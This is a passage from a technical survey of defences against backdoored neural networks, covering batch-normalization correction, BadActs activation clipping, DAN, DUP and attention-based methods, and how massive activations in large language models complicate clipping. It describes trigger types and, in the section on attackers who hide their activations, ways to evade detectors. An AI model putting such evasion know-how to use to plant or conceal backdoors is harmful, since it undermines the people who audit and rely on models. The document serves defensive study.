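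They work this out exactly for a small network and two classes. Clean inputs of the source class follow a normal distribution centred at −c, and those of the target class one centred at c, with the same spread in every direction. The trigger moves source inputs by δ on average and multiplies their standard deviation by r. A neuron with input weights w, followed by batch normalization, then has the same distribution on triggered inputs as on clean source inputs if the layer's stored values are replaced by

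m* = r·m + (r − 1)(w · c) + w · δ  and  v* = r²·v

(Li and colleagues print r instead of r² in the second formula, but their derivation of m* requires r².) If the trigger doesn't change the spread, r is 1, so the variance stays the same and the correction only adds w · δ, the trigger's effect on the neuron, to the stored mean.

The neuron described earlier has a mean value of 0 on clean images and 4 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the network gives the attacker's label whenever the value exceeds 2, then 97.7% of triggered images receive that label without a defence. Subtracting 4 cuts this to 2.3%, the same share as for clean images. Subtracting only 2 moves the triggered mean to the threshold, so 50% still receive the attacker's label. Capping the value at 3, which clean images almost never reach, would change nothing because 3 is still above the threshold.

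The theorem in the paper generalises this pattern. Let α run from 0, for full correction, to 1, for none, with the stored mean and standard deviation moving in proportion between their corrected and original values. Source accuracy then falls steadily as α rises, provided that

- the network gets more than half of each class right on clean inputs,
- the attack succeeds more than half the time, and
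- the trigger doesn't increase the spread (r ≤ 1).

At full correction, source accuracy equals the network's accuracy on clean inputs of the source class. In the proof, the difference between the two class scores is normally distributed, so the chance that the true class scores higher depends only on the mean of that difference divided by its standard deviation. This ratio changes linearly with α, and the first three conditions make its slope negative.

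The three conditions are mild, but the setting is restrictive. The hidden layer has a linear activation function, so the whole network computes a linear function of its input, and the triggered inputs are a shifted and rescaled copy of the clean ones. Full correction is guaranteed to work in such a case, but a real trigger can also destroy information. If a trigger set some neuron to exactly 4 on every image, subtracting 4 would restore the right average, but no correction could recover the differences the neuron used to register between a ship and a frog.

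### From the theorem to a working defence

The correction requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. Li and colleagues therefore depend on an existing detector to establish that there is a backdoor and to reconstruct its trigger. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each ordered pair of classes, search for the smallest change that makes the network classify images of the first class as the second. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so an abnormally small change suggests an attack and serves as an estimate of the trigger.
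2. Add the estimated trigger to clean images from the affected classes, and record a histogram of each neuron's values with and without it.
3. Adjust the stored means and standard deviations until the triggered histograms are as close as possible to the clean ones. Histograms are necessary because real activations aren't normally distributed, so matching means and variances alone would not align them.
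4. At run time, keep the original network's answer unless it is a suspected target label. In that case, run the corrected network too. If the two disagree, flag the input and use the corrected network's label.

For neurons without batch normalization, the paper defines a similar transformation that shifts and rescales a value, then clips it to a range. In the CIFAR-10 network, the method changes fewer than 10,000 stored numbers and none of the 11 million trained weights.

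The table shows average results on CIFAR-10 for attacks with a single target class, in percent. The defender has 1,000 clean images.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Source accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 95.7 | 1.4 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 90.3 |
| Faint chessboard | 96.9 | 1.3 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Warping | 91.5 | 0.4 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
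| Patch, with labels left correct | 93.0 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Cartoon image blended in | 97.3 | 12.8 | 62.5 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| Faint stripes across the image | 99.9 | 1.6 | 33.6 | 92.7 | 87.2 |

The chessboard result is the most interesting because this trigger defeated many of the caps. The pattern in the table changes pixels by 2 steps out of 255, while Wang and colleagues used 3. At 3 steps, correction left an ASR of 4.0% and source accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 26.2% and 52.1% for their best set of caps. A shift can undo many moderate changes that a cap would not affect. However, the caps needed half as many clean images and did not require an estimate of the trigger.

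The results with the striped trigger show how much the theorem leaves out. After the correction, almost no triggered images received the attacker's label, but nearly two thirds received some other wrong label. The stripes may have damaged the evidence for the true class, or the reconstructed trigger may have been a poor match for the real one. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

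Editing stored statistics also needs less data than retraining. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method, also reconstructs a trigger, but then fine-tunes the whole network on correctly labeled images that contain it. With ten clean images per class, the patch attack's ASR was 25.3% after Neural Cleanse and 1.9% after the correction, while source accuracy was 68.4% after Neural Cleanse and 88.1% after the correction. *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the same work, reports that the correction takes less than 165 seconds, while training the network takes about 20 minutes.

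The corrected network can be wrong about clean images of the target class. If these images also give the example neuron a mean of 4, subtracting 4 would push 97.7% of them below the threshold. Real networks have many other neurons that distinguish clean target-class images from triggered ones. Li and colleagues found that the corrected network wrongly flagged 6% to 20% of the clean images, depending on the attack. With ten classes and one target, this lowers overall accuracy by a point or two. In a balanced two-label task, half of all clean inputs belong to the target class, so a false-flag rate of 14% would lower accuracy by about seven points.

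Li and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the network to keep clean and triggered activations close together. The correction still reduced the attack's ASR from 99.8% to 0.7%, with a source accuracy of 85.0%. The correction's dependence on the detector is the more serious weakness. The first step searches for small patches or faint perturbations, so it may miss other kinds of triggers and leave the defender with nothing to correct.

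### Fine-tuning against movement toward the target class

Some triggers are ordinary objects. A face-recognition system might identify anyone in sunglasses as the manager, and sunglasses vary in shape, colour and position, so no single patch represents them. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam et al., 2025) uses only the direction in which the trigger moves activations, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger.

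The prototype P_c of a class c is roughly the average activation of its clean images in a late layer. The vector V_c = P_t − P_c points from that class to the target class t. In experiments with backdoored networks, the trigger moved the activations of class-c images in nearly the same direction as V_c, at least in the later layers. The defender can compute V_c from clean images alone.

The defence fine-tunes the network on the clean set with an extra penalty. For an image x of class c with activations f(x), the loss is

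L = L_o + λ · cos(∇L_p, V_c),  where  L_p = ‖f(x) − P_c‖

L_o is the ordinary classification loss, and λ is 10 in most experiments. The gradient ∇L_p points from the class prototype toward the image's activations, so the cosine is large when an image deviates from its class toward the target. Training reduces such deviations. The penalty applies to clean images, on the reasoning that even these have some component in the direction the backdoor uses.

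Amula and colleagues tested this on photographs of ten celebrities for each trigger. The celebrities wore real sunglasses, while Snapchat filters added the tattoos and masks.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.2 | 5.0 | 93.3 | 71.7 |
| Tattoo | 72.1 | 2.4 | 78.4 | 86.5 |
| Mask | 99.7 | 3.3 | 69.2 | 63.5 |

After I-BAU, the sunglasses attack still had an ASR of 82.9%. With the best competing method overall, the ASR was 26.0% for sunglasses and 48.2% for masks, but only 9.2% for the tattoo, which always looked the same. Variation in the trigger seems to make the other methods fail.

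Removing the sunglasses backdoor lowered clean accuracy by almost 22 points, which few operators would accept. The paper also doesn't report source accuracy, so it's unclear from the paper whether the repaired network recognises a celebrity wearing sunglasses. Amula and colleagues call their defence the first against such semantic triggers. Fine-Pruning had removed a sunglasses backdoor in 2018, although the trigger in that attack was one particular pair of sunglasses.

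The standard version requires the target class, which Neural Cleanse provides. Another version treats each class in turn as the target. On the sunglasses attack, it reached an ASR of 1.7% but lowered clean accuracy further, to 63.3%. Both versions need a fixed list of classes, but neither uses stored statistics.

### Layer normalization and RMS normalization

Transformers for language normally use a different kind of normalization. Text comes in sequences of different lengths, and a generative model produces one token at a time, so statistics taken across a batch are awkward to use. Layer normalization instead rescales each hidden state by that state's own statistics. For a hidden state x with coordinates x_1 to x_d, it computes

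LN_i(x) = γ_i · (x_i − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β_i

where mean(x) and sd(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the d numbers in that one hidden state. RMS normalization, which many recent language models use, leaves out the mean:

RMS_i(x) = γ_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

Batch normalization computes statistics for one neuron over many examples, whereas these two methods compute them for one example over many neurons. They recompute the statistics for every token and discard them after use. Their layers keep only γ and, in layer normalization, β. Poisoned training can influence these, as it can any weight, but they aren't averages, so a defender can't compute what they should be from clean text and look for a mismatch.

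These methods also change what a trigger does to individual neurons. Take a hidden state with four coordinates, (1, 2, 3, 6), and set every γ to 1 and every β to 0. Layer normalization turns it into (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). If a trigger adds 8 to the last coordinate, the result is (−0.76, −0.57, −0.38, 1.72). The last coordinate changes by only 0.12, less than the first and third, because the large value also raises the mean and standard deviation. Batch normalization would have shifted the last coordinate by 8 divided by a constant and left the others unchanged. The effect is much smaller in a real hidden state with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, unless the trigger produces an enormous value or changes many coordinates at once. Still, a trigger that adds a constant before layer normalization doesn't generally add a constant after it, so the correction by Li and colleagues, which can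 undo a constant shift exactly, may not fully undo the trigger's effect.

### What a defender can use instead

The most direct substitute is to gather statistics on clean text. The defender runs the clean set through the model and records the mean and variance of each neuron, or its whole distribution. Yi and colleagues do this for the output of each transformer block, and use the result to judge individual inputs. Zheng and colleagues compare clean statistics with those stored during training, which clean text can't supply. A defender with only clean statistics can therefore notice an abnormal input when it arrives, but can't use that comparison to find the backdoor neurons beforehand.

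The entropy test can still be used in principle, because it needs no normalization layer. A company that fine-tunes a language model on data from an untrusted source has both the data and the model, so it could look for neurons whose activation distribution has two peaks. Someone who downloads a finished model could not do this without the training data.

Li and colleagues point out that a defender can always insert batch normalization between two layers of a trained network that lacks it. The defender would measure m and v on clean text and set γ = √v and β = m, so that the new layer initially returns its input unchanged. Replacing m with m* then applies the correction. If the trigger doesn't change the spread, this amounts to subtracting one fixed vector from the hidden state. The defender would still need triggered examples to calculate that vector. All the networks that Li and colleagues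 tested already had batch normalization, so their results don't show how well an inserted layer would work in a transformer.

An inserted layer contains only what the defender puts into it, so it has no trace of the poisoned data either. The lack of stored statistics matters less when less of the training data is poisoned. Experiments on classifiers commonly poison 10% of the data, and at that rate stored statistics would be valuable evidence. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest language model with poisoned documents that made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if that model had stored a mean and variance for every neuron, triggered values would have had to lie about 250 standard deviations from the clean mean to raise a neuron's stored variance by 10%.

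## How was activation purification carried over to text classifiers?

BadActs (Yi et al., 2024) is the most complete defence built on activation statistics from clean text. It scores each input by its abnormal neurons, then clips the activations of suspicious inputs.

### Word-space and feature-space triggers

Yi and colleagues divide triggers into word-space and feature-space triggers. A word-space trigger consists of particular words, such as the rare word "cf" or a fixed sentence about a 3D movie. A feature-space trigger is a property of the whole text, such as HiddenKiller's sentence structure or StyleBkd's Bible style.

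ONION's word-by-word deletion works only if one word accounts for most of a text's perplexity. If a review contains both "cf" and "mn", deleting just one of them hardly changes the perplexity. A trigger sentence is even harder to detect, because each of its words fits the words around it. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested ONION on SST-2, a standard set of short film reviews labeled positive or negative. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of clean reviews, ONION missed 17% of the reviews with one rare trigger word, 46% of those with two, and all of those with a trigger sentence.

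A syntactic trigger contains no odd word for a defence like ONION to delete. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that ONION cut the success rate of two insertion attacks by more than 47% on average, but cut the success rate of a syntactic attack by only 6.4%. A defence designed to remove syntactic triggers did fairly well in the same experiments, so editing the text can work, but the defender has to know which property of the text to edit.

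### Measuring distance from clean text

Before BadActs, Chen and colleagues had built a detector called DAN that looks only at hidden states. It uses the hidden state f_i(x) of BERT's special classification token after each layer i. On the clean set, it computes the average hidden state c_ij for each class j, and a covariance matrix Σ_i, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. The distance of a new text x from clean text is then

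M_i(x) = min over j of (f_i(x) − c_ij)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (f_i(x) − c_ij)

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations that are rare in clean text. Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above average, the squared distance is 4.2. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the squared distance is 80, although each neuron is still 2 away from its own average.

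How well triggered texts can be separated from clean ones depends heavily on the layer. Chen and colleagues measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered text is further from clean data than a random clean text, so 50% is chance. For a rare-word trigger, AUROC was 54% in the first layer and 100% from the seventh to the eleventh. For RIPPLES, the attack by Kurita and colleagues, it peaked at 99% in the sixth layer and fell to 52% in the last, probably because the model's representation of a triggered review by then closely resembles that of a genuine positive review.

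Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, DAN standardises each layer's distance using held-out clean texts and keeps the largest. Across four attacks, this missed an average of 0.8% of triggered reviews, compared with 70% when using the last layer alone.

DAN also did better than the detectors STRIP, which perturbs a text many times and measures how much the predictions vary, and RAP, which adds a specially chosen word and measures how far the label's probability falls. Across six attacks on SST-2, DAN missed 0.5% of triggered reviews, RAP 9.3% and STRIP 77.4%. These attacks all inserted words or sentences, so the results don't show how DAN handles feature-space triggers. DAN also doesn't provide a corrected label for the texts it flags.

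### How BadActs scores an input

BadActs treats each neuron separately. For neuron k, it fits a normal distribution to the activations on the clean set, with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, and counts the neuron as normal if its activation is within three standard deviations of the mean. The score, called NAS, is the share of normal neurons:

NAS(x) = (number of neurons with |a_k(x) − μ_k| ≤ 3σ_k) / (total number of neurons)

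With one hidden state per layer, BERT-base has 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons. A normally distributed value falls more than three standard deviations from the mean 0.27% of the time, so about 25 neurons will do so by chance on an ordinary input, which gives a NAS of 0.9973. If the neurons were independent, this count would have a standard deviation of about 5. Real neurons are correlated, so the count varies more, but its average is still about 25.

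If a trigger raises 100 of the neurons by two standard deviations each, about 16 of them will fall outside their intervals, and the expected total outside will rise from 25 to about 40. That total is three standard deviations above normal if the neurons are independent. Counting the neurons outside their intervals across the whole network can therefore reveal a trigger that no single neuron would.

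This approach needs less clean data than DAN. It estimates two numbers per neuron, or 1,536 for a layer of 768 neurons, while a covariance matrix for the same layer has 295,296 distinct entries. However, BadActs can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as the two correlated neurons that moved in opposite directions.

The defender sets the threshold on clean text by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, and Yi and colleagues accept about 20%. BadActs can tolerate a rate this high because it runs flagged inputs through a clipped version of the model instead of refusing them, and the clipped model still classifies most clean text correctly. If clipping lowers accuracy by five points on the fifth of clean inputs that are flagged, accuracy across all clean inputs falls by only one point.

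### How BadActs corrects a flagged input

Each neuron has a lower bound l_k and an upper bound u_k, and the clipped model replaces any activation outside these bounds with the nearer one:

h̄_k = min{max{h_k, l_k}, u_k}

The three-sigma interval would be too wide. In the example, suppose that each of the 100 neurons adds 0.1 times its activation to the target label's score, and that its activation on clean text has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising all 100 activations by 2 adds 20 to the score. Clipping at ±3 would still leave an average increase of 19.2, while clipping at ±1 would leave 9.2. If the true label had led by 12 before the increase, the attack would be stopped by clipping at ±1 but not at ±3.

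The narrow bounds do little harm to clean text because the changes have different signs and largely cancel out. If the neurons are independent, the target's score typically changes by about 0.4. BadActs therefore searches for the narrowest intervals that preserve the model's behaviour on the clean set by minimising

mean over clean x and labels c of [f̄_c(x) − f_c(x)]² + λ · (width of the intervals)

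Here f_c and f̄_c are the logits for label c before and after clipping. Clean accuracy must not fall below a minimum, which limits how far the intervals can shrink.

BadActs takes its logit term, weight λ and accuracy floor from MMBM and MMAC, the clipping methods for images. It gives every neuron a lower bound as well as an upper one, as MMAC does for LeakyReLU, because hidden states can be negative. It penalises the width of the interval between the bounds, whereas MMBM penalises the size of the upper bound. A neuron whose normal values are all near 10 can therefore keep a narrow interval around 10. Unlike MMAC, BadActs doesn't search for artificial inputs with large margins. Such a search is awkward for text because separate tokens can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

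Like Wang and colleagues' MMDF, the two-stage design keeps the original answer for unflagged inputs. But MMDF rules out the original label whenever it flags an input. With two labels, this would reverse every flagged answer, including the correct ones, so a 20% false-alarm rate would badly reduce accuracy on clean inputs. For flagged inputs, BadActs uses the clipped model's answer even when it matches the original.

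### What BadActs achieved, and what others measured

Yi and colleagues tested two word-space and two feature-space attacks on four datasets: SST-2, YELP reviews, HSOL (posts labeled for hateful or offensive language) and AG News (news items on four topics). The average AUROC for detection was 95.8% for NAS, 86.1% for DAN, 62.0% for RAP and 51.9% for STRIP, which was barely better than chance. DAN's score shows that hidden states carry much of the signal even without BadActs' way of counting.

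Purification was less successful than detection. After BadActs, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 25% over the twelve combinations of the four attacks with SST-2, HSOL and AG News. The syntactic attack on SST-2 still succeeded about half the time. That is much better than the 93.5% ASR after ONION, but it would not make the model safe against this attack.

Two later teams retested BadActs on BERT and got worse results. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, found an average ASR of 51.1% over the same twelve combinations, about twice the original figure. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP* (AAAI 2026), retested it on SST-2. Both teams poisoned 20% of the training data. The table gives their SST-2 results in percent.

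| Trigger | No defence: ASR (Zhang) | ONION: ASR (Zhang) | BadActs: ASR (Zhang) | BadActs: clean accuracy (Zhang) | BadActs: ASR (Hu) | BadActs: clean accuracy (Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95.9 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 89.4 | 37.8 | 82.4 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.2 | 86.8 | 50.6 | 89.6 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Bible style | 70.1 | 71.1 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 45.6 | 76.9 |
| Syntax | 94.6 | 94.8 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 42.1 | 78.6 |

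In the first retest, BadActs still did better than ONION against every trigger, but it barely weakened the syntactic attack. In the second, it weakened that attack much more but lowered clean accuracy to between 71% and 82%. The two teams may have traded clean accuracy against protection differently, one by using wider intervals and the other by using narrower ones. Both were presenting rival defences and had little reason to tune BadActs carefully. But a defender who downloads the method is in much the same position, and should expect results closer to theirs than to the original ones.

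On AG News, Zhang and colleagues found that the rare-word attack succeeded more often with BadActs (92.8%) than without it (83.6%), which is harder to explain. ONION, which deletes words, cut the success rate to 6.8%, so deletion is still the better choice when the trigger is a single odd word.

Hu and colleagues also retested the detectors on four models and three datasets. NAS had an average AUROC of 94.6%, close to the original figure, but it was much weaker against some triggers. With BERT on SST-2, its AUROC was above 99% for the rare word and the fixed sentence, 81.9% for the Bible style and 72.8% for the syntactic trigger. With the false-alarm rate set to about 5%, it missed 92% of the syntactic attacks. Missed inputs never reach the clipped model, so changing the bounds can't help with them. This helps explain the 20% false-alarm rate, and may also account for some of the attacks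 that survived purification.

### Later defences that use hidden states

Hu and colleagues' own method, DUP, also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but measures it from the average of all clean texts instead of from the nearest class average. It uses only the three layers in which the classes of clean text are most clearly separated. DUP adds a second measurement based on how the hidden state changes between layers. It stacks these changes as the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values s_1, s_2, …. The ratio s_1 / (s_1 + s_2 + …) is high if the changes lie mostly along one direction, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a trigger.

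The combined detector reached an AUROC of 90.3% against the syntactic trigger on BERT. Most of the improvement over NAS came from the distance, which scored 89.3% on its own. The second measurement helped greatly in one case, a rare-word attack on the model BART, where it raised AUROC from 85.7% to 99.3%.

DUP then repairs the model instead of correcting individual inputs. It adds a small set of weights and trains them to move the model's output on flagged texts as far as possible from the backdoored model's output, while keeping its answers on clean texts correct. On SST-2 with BERT, this cut the ASR to between 0.2% and 5.8% for the four triggers, with clean accuracy between 89% and 90%.

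These results are much better than BadActs's in the same comparison, but the paper reports purification results only for SST-2, which has two labels, so moving away from the attacker's label necessarily means moving toward the correct one. With four news topics, the same training could replace the attacker's label with another wrong one.

### Later defences that use attention

Other defences use attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's hidden state in a transformer draws on the other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate these amounts separately. An inserted trigger word tends to receive a large share of the attention.

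Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine this with the gradient, which measures how strongly a token affects the predicted label's logit. For each token t, their method X-GRAAD computes

score(t) = (attention received by t − average attention received) × (gradient size at t / average gradient size)

If the highest score in a text is above a threshold, the method inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token and classifies the text again. For example, "cf" might become "cqf", which no longer matches the trigger. On BERT, the attack success rate fell to 0.0% for all three attacks on all three datasets. The results were weaker on ALBERT, a more compact model. On SST-2, an attack that substitutes words still succeeded 20.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 81.5%.

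X-GRAAD uses the model's internals to find the trigger but removes it by editing the text, so it has the same basic limitation as ONION. Misspelling one word would not remove a trigger that depends on the order of the clauses. The main experiments use only word-level triggers.

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, also from AAAI 2026, Jin, Li and colleagues found that a trigger makes different attention heads attend to text in unusually similar ways, a sign that doesn't depend on one token. They compared pairs of heads in a version of Llama 2 with the HiddenKiller backdoor, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The 99th percentile of similarity was 0.89 on clean inputs and 0.97 on triggered ones.

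Jin and colleagues' method marks attention heads as suspicious if they are both unusually similar to another head and important to the output. It trains these heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe heads, then fine-tunes the model on clean data, changing the suspicious heads less than the others. On a BERT sentiment classifier, this cut the attack success rate of HiddenKiller, which uses a syntactic trigger, from 94.2% to 15.7%. PURE, an earlier method that removes heads with suspicious attention patterns, left it at 35.3%. According to Jin and colleagues, PURE did worse because it looks for attention concentrated on a trigger word, whereas a syntactic trigger spreads attention over many tokens.

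Both steps of the method are necessary. Matching the heads without fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 15.0%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 81.1%, compared with 90.0% for the full method. Fine-tuning alone preserved accuracy but left the ASR at 67.3%.

### Attackers who hide their activations

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty on the distance between the hidden states of triggered and clean texts. Chen and colleagues found that this raised DAN's miss rate on SST-2 from 0% to 1.5% for a rare word and from 0.3% to 10.2% for a trigger sentence. The penalty reduced this distance overall, but triggered texts still looked abnormal in some layers, and DAN uses the most abnormal layer. The same kind of attack raised the ASR after DUP from 5.8% to 12.3% for the Bible style and from 5.5% to 8.4% for the syntactic trigger.

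These experiments suggest that hiding a trigger in every layer at once is difficult, at least with this penalty. They are weaker evidence about BadActs as a whole, because Yi and colleagues appear to have tested their adaptive attacker only against clipping applied to every input, without the detector. An attacker might do better by keeping the number of abnormal neurons low, since an input that passes the detector isn't clipped.

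### What BadActs relies on

BadActs doesn't need to know the target label or the trigger, but it needs a fixed set of labels. The search for bounds compares logits label by label, and the accuracy floor requires clean texts with known correct answers. A summary or a reply to a question has no single correct label that could be used to check whether the clipped model still works.

The method also assumes one decision per input. It reduces a text to 9,216 activations, computes one score and chooses between two versions of the model. If a defender scored each token from a generative model, a 20% false-alarm rate would flag about 40 tokens in an ordinary 200-token answer. Correcting any of them could change the rest of the answer.

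The neurons' activations have to roughly follow a normal distribution. In other distributions, up to a ninth of the values can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would put up to 1,024 neurons outside that range on ordinary text instead of 25. The defender would still get the chosen false-alarm rate, because the threshold comes from clean examples, but a trigger that moves a few dozen neurons would be much harder to detect. Some neurons in large language models have activations that are very far from normally distributed.

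Classifiers can break this assumption too. Suppose a neuron's activation is near −2 on negative reviews and near 2 on positive ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. Fitting one normal distribution to all the reviews gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 and an interval from −6.2 to 6.2. A trigger could raise the activation from −2 to 6 on a negative review, and it would still be inside the interval. DAN measures distance from the nearest class average, so it would place the same activation eight standard deviations from the positive average.

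Finally, the clean set must come from the same task as the inputs, because the means, intervals and threshold all depend on the text in that set. If a defender calibrates BadActs on film reviews but uses it on restaurant reviews, unfamiliar vocabulary could push neurons outside their intervals just as a trigger does, and the method would then clip the activations of harmless inputs. Defenders of a sentiment classifier can usually collect suitable examples, but a general-purpose assistant receives code, letters, medical questions and text in many languages, so a few hundred clean examples cover very little of its normal use.

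## Can the activations of a large language model be clipped safely?

BadActs counts a neuron as abnormal when its activation lies more than three standard deviations from its average on clean text. Many large language models produce a few activations far outside any such range on harmless text. Some of these models stop working without them, so clipping can damage a model that has no backdoor.

### Outlier features and massive activations

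Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied extreme activation values in *LLM.int8()* because they wanted to store models in fewer bits. They define an outlier feature as a coordinate of the hidden state that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. Their smallest model, with 125 million weights, had only one outlier feature. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion weights, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. A model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 outlier values on a 2,048-token text, all in the same six coordinates. BERT-base has 110 million weights, so tests of BadActs on BERT provide little evidence about how clipping would affect outlier features in larger models.

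*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. LLaMA2-7B produces at most four per text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token. In several other models, they also occur at commas and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

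In a table of a layer's hidden states, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, an outlier feature is a column with many large entries, and a massive activation is a single enormous entry. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a coordinate with massive activations. The definitions make an overlap unlikely, because a spike at one or two tokens in a long text falls short of the 6% of tokens required for an outlier feature. The distinction is less clear in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows a version of GPT-2 in which certain coordinates are large at every token and largest at the first.

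### How massive activations arise, and their role in attention

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. This running total is the residual stream, and a large value added early stays in it until a later layer cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this process in several models. In LLaMA2-7B, the spikes come from the second layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For a spiking token, the MLP's output in coordinate k is approximately

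output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalized hidden state, s is a direction that all the spiking coordinates share, and λ_k is a very large constant. When x points along s, all these coordinates spike together, in nearly fixed proportions.

Layers near the end of the model add values that nearly cancel the large ones produced by early layers. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) measured this in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-13B, an early layer produces −1,211 in one coordinate of the first token, and the last two layers produce 415 and 824 in the same coordinate.

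In between, the spikes give every layer nearly the same normalized input for the first token, whatever the text. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates: one is 2,600, another is −1,500, and the rest have magnitudes of about 0.3. RMS normalization divides them all by about 47, which turns the two spikes into 55 and −32 and shrinks the other coordinates to magnitudes below 0.01, so almost nothing specific to the text remains.

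This constant vector gives attention heads somewhere to put attention they don't need. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to what the head does. The first token is the only one that every token can attend to, and Kaul and colleagues found that it receives the most attention in up to 98% of the heads in Llama models. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that spiking tokens also have unusually small value vectors, which are what a token contributes to a head's output. A head that gives 90% of its attention to such a token therefore produces a weak output. If the spike disappeared and the head spread all its attention over the other tokens, their contribution would be ten times as large.

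Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as constants that the model uses as fixed biases, while An and colleagues argue that they work as scaling factors, because the share of attention that the spiking tokens receive varies with the head and the text. On either account, the spike has to be present for attention to work as it did in training. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also reports that training can suppress either the spikes or the concentration of attention without making the model worse at predicting text. Existing models depend on the spikes because of how developers designed and trained them.

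### What happens when the extreme values are removed

Sun and colleagues tested this dependence by changing massive activations at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation continue. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) rose from 5.47 to a number too large for the software to represent. Its average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect.

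Setting each massive activation to its average over 100 other texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. In LLaMA2-13B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their averages left it at 4.88. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of only 141, so replacing it with its mean changes little. The model depends on the value but hardly on how it varies between texts. A clip that held the value close to its mean should therefore be harmless, while one that reduced it to an ordinary size could ruin the model.

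Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
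| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the values to their mean was harmless in nearly every case, but setting them to zero destroyed some models and barely affected others, even within the Gemma family. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign of which models would fail, so a defender has to run the test on their own model.

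They also found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models produced massive activations only when the text started with the special token that marks its beginning. A defender who recorded clean activations without that token would miss these massive activations and set bounds that clip them during normal use, when the token is present.

Outlier features also matter to a model's performance. When Dettmers and colleagues set these features to zero, in at most seven coordinates, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven other coordinates at random raised it by 0.1%.

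### How much models differ

No single numerical bound would suit every model. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report maximum activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. The gap arises partly because they recorded activations at particular words. Raman and colleagues found values of about −300 at the first token of LLaMA3.1-8B. Li and Subramani probably missed such spikes because Llama models put a special token before the text, where measurements at words would not capture them. Qwen2.5 doesn't add this token by default, so its spikes can fall on the first word.

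*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through newer models. The maximum activation was 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 35,328 in Qwen3-32B and 696,320 in the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. Larger models within a family usually had higher maxima, but differences between families were much greater. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar total size.

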